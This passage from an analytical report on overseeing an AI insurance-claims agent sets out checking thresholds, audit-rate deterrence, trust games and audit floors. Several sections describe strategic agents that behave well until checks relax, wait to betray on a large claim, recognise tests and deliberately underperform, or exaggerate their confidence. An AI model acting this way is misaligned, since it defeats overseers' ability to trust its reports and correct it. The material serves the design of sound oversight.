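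If the true error rate is 10%, the specialists find at least two errors about 95% of the time, and full checking then saves the insurer $35,000 over the week. If the true rate is 1%, they have a 7% chance of finding two or more by bad luck, in which case full checking wastes $5,500. When both cases are weighted by their probabilities, the sample is worth about $2,900 in the following week alone, about forty times its net cost.

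This information is valuable only because it can change what the insurer does. If the insurer were going to retire the agent next week, or would keep the same policy whatever the specialists found, the sample would be useful only for the errors it caught. The information is most valuable when the estimate is uncertain and many future claims depend on it. Fifty checks already detect the bad case 95% of the time, so another 50 can't add much. This is why it makes sense to check a sample of the claims below the threshold rather than all or none of them.

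The same reasoning helps decide where to sample. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies how to divide a shared budget of human checks on AI predictions among tasks, when each check both improves an estimate and helps show where the next would be most useful. The method favours tasks that look difficult or that little is known about yet. It matched the accuracy of an even spread with up to 22.7% fewer checks on synthetic data, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 tasks and more than 2,000 respondents. An even random sample may therefore be good enough for an organisation that cannot run an adaptive one.

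### A graded allocation

The threshold rule gives an all-or-nothing answer for each kind of claim. Azevedo derives a graded one. The quantity to choose, α, is the share of each kind of work that the AI system handles under oversight. It is easy to mistake for the review rate, which is a different quantity. Azevedo writes σ for the agent's raw support, which is 1 − p, and looks for the values of α that minimise the total of

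α² × √g, where g = 1/(σ(1 − σ)),

while still delivering a required amount of correct work. Squaring α builds in the assumption that each further unit of supervised work of the same kind costs more than the last. The factor g is the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply data distinguish one success rate from another close to it. It is smallest when the agent is right half the time and grows without limit as the agent approaches always right or always wrong.

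The solution makes α proportional to σ × √(σ(1 − σ)), up to a ceiling that can rise with the agent's record. This expression peaks at σ = 0.75, when the agent is right 75% of the time. It is 17% below the peak when the agent is right 90% of the time, and 70% below at 99%. Azevedo attributes this shape to the returns to review, which are low both when most outputs need rework and when review rarely finds an error.

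That explanation suits review effort better than it suits delegated work. Taken literally, and ignoring the ceiling, the formula implies that the insurer should delegate injury claims, which the agent gets right 90% of the time, at almost four times the rate of windscreen claims, which it gets right 99.5% of the time. Few insurers would want that, but the formula is more plausible as a guide to where reviewers should spend their attention, and it matches the threshold rule in giving windscreen claims little. The two approaches still differ for weak agents, because the value of a check keeps rising with the error rate under the threshold rule, while Azevedo's allocation shrinks once the agent is right less than 75% of the time. The formula also has no term for the loss from an error, so it treats a mistake over a windscreen the same as one over a burnt-out house.

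Azevedo's condition for sufficient review capacity is easier to apply. To raise the share of correct decisions from σ to a target q, with reviews spread evenly over the work, an organisation must review at least

(q − σ)/((1 − σ) × d)

of all cases. An agent that is right 55% of the time, with reviewers who catch 65% of errors, needs review of 85% of its output to reach 80%. The insurer's agent is right on 98.55% of claims. Reviewing all the injury claims, a tenth of the total, raises this to 99.45%. By the formula, the insurer would have to review 69% of its claims to get the same result from an even spread. If it wanted 99.9%, the required share would exceed 100%, so no amount of specialist review would suffice. Azevedo's advice in that situation is not to delegate the task as it stands, but to find a better agent or better reviewers, or to split the task into parts that the system can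 handle.

The evidence for the allocation is thin. In a simulation, routing work to suitable reviewers and prioritising uncertain items raised average quality from 0.545 to 0.579. Azevedo did not compare the method with strong alternatives, such as algorithms that learn where to check as they go. The model assumes that the catch rate is fixed and that agents don't adapt to their reviewers. The allocation is no better than a uniform one when the agent is equally good at every kind of work.

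### When to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent

So far an error has meant a failure of competence, but an agent can also decide differently from its principal because it wants something different. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) examine when a principal should hand decisions to such an agent in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They weigh the agent's accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach (the options and problems open to it). They assume that the principal is uncertain about what the agent believes and wants, and that both parties maximise expected utility.

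Herrmann and colleagues start with universal delegation, where the principal would rather have the agent decide than decide for herself, whatever the problem. If the two share the same aims, an earlier theorem shows that this requires *total trust*, which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t herself. If their aims may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that a stricter condition applies. The agent must share every strict preference between two options that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Hardly any real agent could meet this condition.

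Delegating a limited class of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a forecaster says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain should let the forecaster decide whether to buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, whatever the bet's price. At 50 cents, the forecaster buys only when it is going to rain. At 90 cents, the forecaster never buys, but the person delegating wouldn't have bought at that price either. She does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself, even though she knows the forecaster is underconfident.

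When the principal doesn't know which decisions will come up, Herrmann and colleagues score each party by its expected errors and successes over the problems it is likely to face. In their first illustration, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, but he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. If she delegates to him, she averages about 1.92, so his information doesn't quite make up for his different aims. In another illustration, the two have the same beliefs and aims, but Bob also has access to two more boxes that always give a positive payoff. Delegating raises the average payoff from about 0.67 to 1.9, so Alice should delegate even if Bob charges a modest fee.

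The scoring method is less convincing than the theorems. It counts a missed gain as a loss, so it can rank agents differently than expected payoff would. In one example, the paper recommends that Alice pay Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Otherwise she would leave it shut and get nothing. If Alice cares only about expected money, ruling out one value is worth at most about $29 to her, so she should not pay $50.

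When the insurer leaves a claim unchecked, it is in effect delegating that claim to the agent. The theorems imply that good results on some kinds of claim can't justify leaving the agent unchecked on every kind, though a narrow permission can be reasonable for an agent whose aims are only roughly right. The insurer also has reason to be cautious about extending the agent's reach. An agent allowed to negotiate settlements will meet claimants who try to manipulate it, a problem that didn't arise while it only read files. The model doesn't include checks, and it covers only one decision to delegate, so the principal never learns from results. Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge that systems built on neural networks may not have consistent preferences.

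### Trust as reduced checking

One group of models relies on repeated interaction and defines trust by behaviour: a party trusts its partner when it checks the partner less often. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A player gives up 0.25 to find out what the other did.

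The classic tit-for-tat strategy copies the partner's last move, so it requires a check in every round. Han and colleagues add a trusting strategy that begins in the same way. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the truster keeps cooperating and checks the partner's move in only 25% of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, the truster goes back to tit-for-tat. The researchers also add an exploiter, who cooperates until the truster starts checking less often and then always defects. In a simulated population of 100, players tend to copy those who earn more, and a strategy counts as successful if the population uses it much of the time.

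The trusting strategy was the most common one as long as each check lowered a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did well when checking didn't lower payoffs, but it declined quickly as the reduction grew. When the reduction was very large, players who always defected took over.

Trust also survived only if the trusters kept checking. Under the model's payoff formulas, if trusters check 25% of the time, an exploiter earns about 10 points over 50 rounds against a truster, while two trusters playing each other earn about 46 each. If trusters check only 4% of the time, the exploiter earns about 45, nearly as much as the 49 that each truster earns when playing another. In the simulations, exploiters took over when trusters checked too rarely and each check reduced the checker's payoff by a moderate amount.

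Trust almost disappeared when stakes were high and the relationship was short. With an average of 20 rounds and payoffs a thousand times larger, the exploiting strategy dominated. In longer games, the trusting strategy was the most common even at high stakes, because many rounds of cooperation made up for the few in which the truster lost out.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games and to players who make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into lasting retaliation after a single slip, whereas a truster overlooks slips in the rounds it doesn't check. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of moves. Overlooking slips is less helpful in insurance, where an unnoticed error still costs $500. Checking in 4% of rounds instead of 25% increased cooperation in games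 where defecting is less tempting, but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. How much an overseer can reduce checking therefore depends partly on how much the other party gains by cheating.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a game between users of AI systems and the developers who build them. Developers can save money by selling unsafe systems, but they risk a penalty. An outcome where developers build safe systems and most users adopt them is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. When the penalty was lower than the cost of safety, the simulated outcomes depended heavily on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, developers came to build safe systems. When it was medium, users relaxed once systems were safe, developers then cut corners, and users became vigilant again, in repeated cycles.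 When it was high, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

None of these models draws on observed behaviour. The two studies of the prisoner's dilemma fix the rate of checking in advance and assume that lost trust never returns. They also assume that the exploiter knows exactly when the truster will check less, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case for trust. Copying the most successful strategy reasonably describes vendors competing for customers, but it describes a single trained model less well. The models still include a risk that p × d × L omits, which is that checking less can change how the other party behaves.

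### Whether the stakes alone should decide

An insurer could ignore the agent's track record and decide how much to check based only on the stakes. Serious errors may be impossible to undo, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before deployment can't cover everything a flexible agent might do. The insurer would then review every house fire claim and no windscreen claims, however well or badly the agent had performed.

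The threshold rule can be used to test this view. By the rule of three, after n clean checks the insurer can be 95% confident that checks would find errors in fewer than 3/n of claims. To stop routine checking, it needs 3/n to be below c/L, so n must be greater than 3L/c, whatever the catch rate.

| Loss from one error (L) | Threshold error rate | Clean checks needed | Time at 1,000 checks a week | Time at 10 checks a week |
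|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2.2% | 150 | 1 day | 15 weeks |
| $5,000 | 0.22% | 1,500 | 1.5 weeks | 3 years |
| $50,000 | 0.022% | 15,000 | 15 weeks | 29 years |
| $500,000 | 0.0022% | 150,000 | 3 years | 288 years |

These checks cost 3L in total, where L is the loss from one error, regardless of the price of each check. The insurer therefore has to spend $150,000 on reviews that find no errors before it can stop reviewing claims on which an error costs $50,000.

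An agent can build a record this long only if it stays the same for long enough and the work comes up often enough. Suppose a model version lasts a year. If the insurer handles 1,000 similar claims a week and checks them all, it can collect 52,000 clean checks, enough for losses of up to about $173,000. If it handles 10 house fires a week, it can collect 520, enough for losses of only about $1,700. An insurer willing to act on its average estimate instead of a 95% bound could raise these limits about threefold. Even then, no record the agent could build in a year would justify ending routine review of house fires.

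The argument from stakes is therefore right about costly errors in rare kinds of work. In Han and colleagues' model, trust collapsed under the same conditions, high stakes and few rounds. The argument is wrong about frequent, cheap claims, because the record can show within days whether to trust the agent, and an insurer that ignored it would waste its reviewers' time. If an error costs less than about $11, a specialist's check is never worthwhile, even if the agent is always wrong.

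L must also include harm to people outside the firm, such as a claimant who goes without treatment after a wrongful refusal. Because the calculation relies on average losses, it works for losses that the insurer can absorb many times over. If a single loss would bankrupt the insurer, a cap on payments offers better protection than a calculation about checks.

Even where the stakes require a review of every case, the agent's track record still matters, because reviewers miss some errors. If reviewers catch 90% of errors and each missed error costs $50,000, the expected loss after full review is $50 a claim for an agent that errs on 1% of house fire claims and $250 for one that errs on 5%. That difference may decide whether the insurer should use the agent for house fires. Tomašev and colleagues note that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks can make delegating to AI more expensive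 than giving the work to a person.

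## Checking an agent that may behave well in order to be checked less

The threshold rule takes the agent's error rate as given. But an agent that has its own aims and can tell that good results lead to fewer checks may behave well only until checks become rare.

An insurer that faces such an agent needs checks for two purposes. One is to measure how often the agent errs and catch errors it would have made whether or not it was checked. The other is to deter it from misbehaving. If deterrence works perfectly, the audits find no misbehaviour, so under the threshold rule each one was a waste of $10, even though the audits may be the only reason the agent behaves.

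### The deterrence condition

Suppose that the agent, or the vendor behind it, can gain by misbehaving, for instance by approving claims without reading the file. It gains g if nobody notices and loses K if a check catches it, while honest work earns neither. The insurer audits a random share a of claims, and each audit finds misbehaviour with probability d, so the chance of getting caught is a × d. On average, misbehaving is worth

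(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × K.

This is zero or less, so that misbehaviour doesn't pay, when

a × d ≥ g/(g + K).

With g = 1 and K = 9, the chance of getting caught must be at least 10%. A specialist who finds 90% of the misbehaviour in the cases they audit must therefore audit 11% of cases, and a generalist who finds 50% must audit 20%.

The agent's track record does not appear in the condition. After 10,000 clean claims, misbehaving on the next one brings the same gain and carries the same penalty as on the first day, so a good history alone does not lower the required rate. The size of the penalty matters a great deal:

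| Penalty as a multiple of the gain (K/g) | Chance of getting caught needed | Specialist's audit rate | Generalist's audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.1% | 2% |

The catch rate may also be lower for misbehaviour than for mistakes, because a strategic agent has a reason to hide what it did. If specialists find only 30% of well-hidden misbehaviour, the 11% in the table becomes 33%.

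*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of thinking to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies it to benefit claims. In one of its examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone an audit catches falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits slightly more than 25% of the claims for 2, everyone reports honestly. Just below 25%, every applicant entitled to 1 claims 2, and by the paper's formulas the agency's payoff drops from almost 1.9 to 0.25. An overseer who is unsure of g and K should therefore audit well above the calculated rate, because auditing slightly too much does far less harm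 than auditing slightly too little.

### Why the overseer has to commit

The condition assumes that the insurer keeps auditing even when it finds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues analyse what happens when it can stop. In their model, a *solver* produces answers and an *auditor* decides whether to check them. If the solver always behaved, the auditor would save money by never checking, but then the solver would do better by misbehaving. If the solver always misbehaved, the auditor would always check, and the solver would do better by behaving. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the solver sometimes misbehaves and the auditor sometimes checks.

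Oddly, in this mixture the solver's gains and penalties determine how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's costs and rewards determine how often the solver misbehaves. If there are no false alarms, the agent misbehaves on 2.2% of claims, exactly the error rate at which a specialist's check begins to pay for itself. If the insurer follows the threshold rule, a strategic agent has no reason to misbehave less often than that.

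At that point the insurer audits 11% of claims. The audits save only as much as they cost, so 22 bad claims a week still cost the insurer about $11,000, the same as if it had never checked anything. An insurer that commits to auditing 12% whatever it finds, so that good results don't lower the rate, spends $1,200 a week and gives the agent a reason to behave on every claim.

Making the penalty harsher doesn't solve the problem for an insurer that can't commit. If the penalty K rises from 9 to 99, the equilibrium audit rate falls to about 1%, and the agent still misbehaves on 2.2% of claims. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that strong penalties can weaken the incentive to monitor. They also find that behaviour need not settle at the mixed equilibrium, so the insurer might see alternating periods of good conduct and abuse.

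Das and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the principal can commit to an audit policy. They find that, under certain assumptions, a policy that responds to the overall pattern of reports is no better than one the principal fixes in advance. One assumption is that no single applicant can noticeably change the pattern. This is reasonable for benefit claims but doubtful for an AI agent that decides all of an insurer's claims.

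### Agents that wait for a larger prize

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is about deciding whether to trust a partner whose motives are unknown. Only the partner's actions can show that it is reliable, so even a hostile partner has a reason to provide accurate information or useful services for a while to build credibility. It betrays the other party once a single betrayal is worth more than the trust it would destroy.

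Suppose continuing to serve the insurer is worth $20,000 to whoever controls the claims agent, and a single theft is certain to end the contract. The agent then handles every small claim honestly and diverts the first payment above $20,000. This can happen even if the insurer is certain to detect the theft, if the money is gone by the time it notices.

A clean record on small claims also gives no evidence of whether an agent is strategic. If the insurer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is, the insurer should still think so after 10,000 clean small claims, because an honest agent and a strategic one would both produce that record. If the insurer instead saw a 10% chance that the agent carelessly gets 1% of claims wrong, 300 clean checks would lower that chance to about 0.5%. The insurer can protect itself by capping payments below $20,000 or reviewing every claim above that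 amount.

People who are unsure about a partner often start small, a strategy the economist Joel Watson analysed in 1999. In his model, neither side knows the other's intentions. They begin with little at stake, so a betrayal does little damage, and they raise the stakes as the relationship continues. Starting small is meant to get a bad partner to reveal itself early.

Whether a bad agent betrays the insurer early or waits depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the insurer will replace the agent for unrelated reasons, and that the agent cares only about the size of its one betrayal. If betrayal now would gain it 100 and the stakes grow by 3% a week, waiting a week gives it a 95% chance of gaining 103, an expected gain of about 98, so it should betray the insurer at once. If the stakes grow by 10% a week, the expected gain from waiting is 104.5, so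 it should wait. Rapid promotion therefore makes a bad agent less likely to reveal itself while the stakes are low. Waiting is also more attractive if the agent gains something from honest work in the meantime, so even slow growth may not lead a patient agent to reveal itself early.

### Making leniency worth keeping

Regulated firms often comply even when the deterrence condition implies that they won't. *Regulatory Dealing* describes this puzzle for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which rarely pursues the violations it observes. Even the firms it pursues face expected penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation with two inspection groups. Firms caught in violation move to a group with stricter treatment, and they can return to the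 lenient group by complying there.

Suppose complying costs a firm $100 a month, and the fine for a violation is also $100. Inspectors visit 10% of firms in the lenient group each month and 50% in the strict group, so the expected monthly fine for violating is $10 or $50, always less than the cost of complying. A firm that always violates ends up in the strict group and pays an average of $50 a month, while a firm that always complies pays $100. The cheapest plan is to violate in the lenient group and comply in the strict one. The firm then spends an average of ten months in the lenient group, paying one $100 fine, and two months in the strict group, spending $200 on compliance. The total is $300 over 12 months, or $25 a month.

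The firm complies in one month out of six, even though the fine alone would never make compliance worthwhile. With the same number of inspections but no separate groups, the expected fine would be about $17, and the firm would never comply. Even with the groups, though, the firm violates the whole time it is in the lenient one. An AI agent that acted this way would behave well under close supervision and misbehave as soon as supervision relaxed.

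To get good behaviour in the lenient group as well, the regulator has to increase what an agent loses when it is removed from that group. The value of lenient treatment then becomes part of K, and a larger K lowers the audit rate needed for deterrence. This is one way a good record can justify checking a strategic agent less. It works only if the agent has something to lose and expects to be around long enough to lose it.

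Evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved laboratory participants between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of bounded rationality accounted for the difference. Raymond (1999), in an article with the same main title as Harrington's, shows that the result may not hold when firms have different compliance costs that the regulator doesn't know. This is a serious problem for AI oversight, where the overseer knows even less about what the agent stands to gain. *Regulatory Dealing* also offers a rival explanation for the EPA's leniency, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others.

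### Random and scheduled checks

The best timing for a check also depends on its purpose. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that pays to inspect it. In the model, a regulator that mainly wants information should inspect at regular intervals. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random with a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an inspection is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was.

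Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality. That knowledge goes out of date at a predictable pace, so it makes sense to inspect again after a set time. But a firm that knows the date of its next inspection has little reason to make an effort until that date approaches, which is a reason to inspect at random. In a 2018 draft, Varas and colleagues describe a policy that combines the two approaches. The regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and inspects at random from the second list.

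In other models, whether inspections should be predictable depends on what the agent's effort achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) considers a worker who is fired if an inspection catches him shirking. Periodic inspections are best if his work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Careful claims handling mostly prevents failures, so it is closer to the second case. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that predictable inspections achieve the highest compliance when the agent can report its own violations and the principal suspends inspections while a reported violation lasts.

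An insurer can avoid part of this problem by storing every decision and drawing its audit sample later. Even if staff audit every Friday, the agent can't know on Tuesday which of its claims they will open. Sampling real claims also avoids a weakness of special test cases, which an agent may recognise as tests. Tomašev and colleagues note that frontier models have sometimes done this and deliberately underperformed.

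The optimal rate need not stay constant either. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), the principal designs the monitoring and dismisses the agent on the first bad signal. The best monitoring in this model makes bad signals less frequent but more precise over time. An insurer could imitate this by replacing many quick audits with fewer thorough ones as the agent's record grows. In the deterrence condition, a higher d would make up for a lower a.

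### When the agent reports its own confidence

Many systems let an agent act alone when it reports high confidence and send the remaining cases to a person. This saves reviewers' time if the reports are accurate, but an agent that benefits from acting alone has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that earns one reward for reporting its confidence accurately and another for acting without approval. The first reward is based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the reported confidence and the outcome. Suppose the insurer lets the agent pay a claim only if it reports at least 90% confidence, and the agent knows it has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 90% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to its expected penalty. If acting without approval is worth more than 0.04 to the agent, it will exaggerate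 its confidence.

The trilemma arises when some of the most useful actions have success rates below the confidence required to act without approval. The agent then can't always choose the most useful action, always report its confidence accurately and always act without approval. It can do any two of these, at least when approval depends on a sharp cut-off and a safer action is available. For example, an agent that always acts without approval can still report its confidence accurately if it replaces difficult actions with easier, less valuable ones.

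Under the model's assumptions, the overseer's best response is to require more confidence than it needs. If acting alone is worth 0.01 to the agent, an insurer that wants the agent to handle only claims with at least an 80% chance of success should require 90%. Agents with at least an 80% chance will then exaggerate to 90% if they have to, while weaker ones would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain by acting alone. If acting alone is worth more than 0.04, no cut-off can separate the two groups. The insurer also has to know how much the agent values acting alone, which is probably the hardest quantity in the model to measure.

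Audits can reveal exaggeration, but detecting small exaggerations takes many audits. Lovén and colleagues prove that, except when success rates are near 0% or 100%, the number of observations needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between reported and actual success. With a 5% limit on each kind of mistake, their formula implies that about 600 audited cases are enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, and about 2,400 for a gap of 5 points. They also propose having a separate critic report the confidence and rewarding it only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic has to estimate the actor's chances of success as accurately as the actor can.

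They tested the prediction by generating up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, and selecting the answer that scored highest on the combined reward. When the reward was only for accurate confidence, selecting from 32 answers halved the average Brier error. Adding a strong reward for clearing the cut-off raised the error by 41%. On tasks where the model's real success rate was below a cut-off of 0.7, 66% of the selected confidence values fell just above it, compared with 19% without selection. The researchers computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and their selection program had access to the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of selecting for such a reward, but provides no evidence that a model would exaggerate on its own initiative.

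*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent's choices over two rounds. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and sees a result only when she delegates. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this model only where reports don't affect the agent's payoff. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without risk.

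A patient agent exaggerates more often as the user becomes more confident in its honesty and ability. While a single failure could still ruin its reputation, it exaggerates only some of the time. Once its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task. An insurer that asks for less evidence as its trust grows may therefore get less accurate reports.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In cases where the theory predicts that it should always exaggerate, it did so only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from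 about 10 percentage points outside the game to 19 inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it.

A formula simulated the user in this experiment, and the researchers supplied the incentive to earn fees, so the 56% doesn't estimate how often deployed agents exaggerate. The experiment does show that a model can distort its reports without being trained to when the situation rewards it. An insurer therefore shouldn't exempt high-confidence claims from random audits. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, fewer than 400 audits of such claims could distinguish 74% accuracy from 87%.

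### Whether an AI system can be deterred

The deterrence condition depends on K, and it is unclear what K is for a language model. Agarwal and colleagues treat a penalty as a training update. They use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A developer can penalise a model in this sense. But the insurer's agent normally runs with fixed weights, so catching it in an audit does not change how it decides later claims unless someone retrains it, replaces it or adds the finding to its instructions.

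Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model against each other. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could try to write a test that made the program fail. A separate controller kept changing the rewards so that the solver would still have a reason to be careful and the auditor would still have a reason to check. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed.

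The solver improved partly by declining to answer more often. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%), but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. The study supports the claim that training can make a model more careful when another model checks it, but it doesn't test whether the prospect of an audit restrains a model that is no longer learning.

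Training on audit results can also reward an agent for hiding misbehaviour as well as for avoiding it, because it penalises only the misbehaviour that the auditor catches. Agarwal and colleagues keep training the auditor because a solver can learn to exploit a fixed one.

A vendor is much easier to deter than a model because it can lose money, contracts and customers, and it can decide how carefully to test an update or how much computation to spend on each claim. Bashir and colleagues' simulations, in which safe development required a penalty larger than the cost of safety, describe this kind of deterrence. To deter the vendor from cutting corners, the insurer can write K into the contract and calculate an audit rate with some confidence.

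Twenty copies of one model are likely to share a policy for when to misbehave, so evidence against one is evidence against all. Suppose the model misbehaves on 5% of 1,000 weekly claims and specialists audit 2% of claims. They then have a 59% chance of catching it at least once in a week and a 97% chance within four weeks. If the insurer would respond by withdrawing every copy, even this low audit rate is a serious threat to a model that cares about staying in use. The threat is weaker if the model doesn't care, or if the vendor is about to replace it. Auditors may also take one mishandled claim for an honest mistake, and a model that misbehaves only once, on a very large claim, has a 1.8% chance of getting caught.

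Finally, most failures are probably mistakes, which no audit rate can deter. For these, the insurer should use the checking threshold to decide when to check, and repair the system when it finds errors. Punishing mistakes as misconduct can teach a system to refuse difficult work or hide its uncertainty. But the insurer often can't tell from a single bad decision whether it was a mistake or misconduct. Errors that cluster on large claims, or that become more frequent after the insurer reduces its checks, are stronger evidence of strategic behavior than errors scattered across ordinary files.

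### The case for an audit floor

An *audit floor* is a minimum audit rate that applies however good the record is. It commits the overseer to keep auditing an agent that may be strategic, as the deterrence condition assumes. It also gives the insurer the fresh evidence needed about an agent that merely makes mistakes.

For the claims agent, the floor costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. At an error rate of 1.5%, 111 specialist audits a week cost about $360 more than they save. A strategic agent that misbehaved on 5% of claims once nobody was checking would cost the insurer $25,000 a week. If an 11% floor prevents this, it is worth having once the insurer thinks there is more than about a 1.4% chance that its agent would behave this way.

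The estimate relies on the assumed penalty of nine times the gain. Even if the agent can't be deterred, the floor still detects misbehaviour on this scale, because its 111 audits would find about five of the 50 bad claims in the first week, along with one or two ordinary mistakes. Detection is a better reason for a floor than deterrence alone, because it doesn't require the insurer to know what the agent wants.

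The main objection is that a uniform floor takes up reviewers' time on decisions where an agent has little to gain from dishonesty, such as windscreen claims. The agent may have a lot to gain from a dishonest decision about a house fire, so the floor should vary with the possible gain. In practice, the insurer will have to set it from rough guesses. A floor is also weak protection against a single large betrayal, because an 11% audit rate would miss it about nine times out of ten. For claims large enough to allow one, the insurer needs to cap the payment or review the decision before paying.

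## How the overseer's expertise changes the best amount of checking

An overseer's expertise can justify more checking or less. An expert's check finds more errors, so it may be worthwhile on claims where a novice's would be wasted. But an insurer needs fewer expert checks to reach a given level of protection, and an expert's time costs more.

Suppose the insurer wants to catch 45% of the errors in its 1,000 weekly claims. Specialists, who catch 90% of the errors in the claims they check, would have to check 500 claims, which would cost $5,000. Generalists, who catch 50%, would have to check 900, but this would cost only $3,600. Generalists find more errors per dollar whatever the error rate. But they miss half the errors even if they check every claim once, so an insurer that wants to catch more than half probably has to pay for specialists.

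### Choosing between a specialist and a generalist

When an error costs $500 and the error rate is p, a specialist's check is worth $450p − $10 on average and a generalist's is worth $250p − $4. A generalist's check breaks even at an error rate of 1.6% and a specialist's at 2.2%. At 3%, both checks are worth $3.50. The insurer should therefore leave claims unchecked below 1.6%, give them to generalists between 1.6% and 3%, and give them to specialists above 3%.

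When the error rate p is between 2.2% and 3%, a specialist's check saves the insurer more than it costs, but a generalist's check gains more. At 2.5%, for example, the specialist's check gains $1.25 and the generalist's gains $2.25. Using a specialist instead of a generalist costs $6 more and catches another 40% of all errors, which saves an extra $200p, so the switch is worthwhile only when p is above 3%.

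| Situation | Nobody checks | Generalist checks | Specialist checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 3% | Above 3% |
| An error costs $5,000 | Below 0.16% | 0.16% to 0.3% | Above 0.3% |
| Generalist catches 40% | Below 2% | 2% to 2.4% | Above 2.4% |
| Generalist catches 30% | Below 2.2% | Never | Above 2.2% |

A loss ten times as large lowers both boundaries to a tenth of their original values. A generalist who catches fewer errors is useful over a narrower range, and the range disappears at a catch rate of 36%, where the generalist finds no more errors per dollar than the specialist. The insurer therefore needs to measure the generalists' catch rate separately for each kind of claim. Generalists may spot a duplicate invoice as reliably as a specialist but miss most exaggerated injuries.

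As an agent improves, the best overseer can change before the best amount of checking does. If the agent's error rate on one type of claim falls from 5% to 2.5%, the insurer should still check every claim of that type, but use generalists instead of specialists. The insurer should drop to the audit floor only when the error rate is below 1.6%. That floor is higher for generalists, who need to audit more often than specialists to deter misbehaviour.

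### How hard a better checker should work

These catch rates are fixed, but a real reviewer can spend more or less effort on each case. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and who decides how carefully to check the result. In one version, a worker with checking ability α who spends effort s catches a share

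1 − 1/(1 + 10αs)

of the AI system's errors, and effort costs 0.5 per unit. If K is the chance of an error multiplied by the net benefit of catching it, the best effort is √(K/(5α)) − 1/(10α), within limits of 0 and 1. With K = 1, this gives:

| Checking ability (α) | Best effort (s) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 90% |

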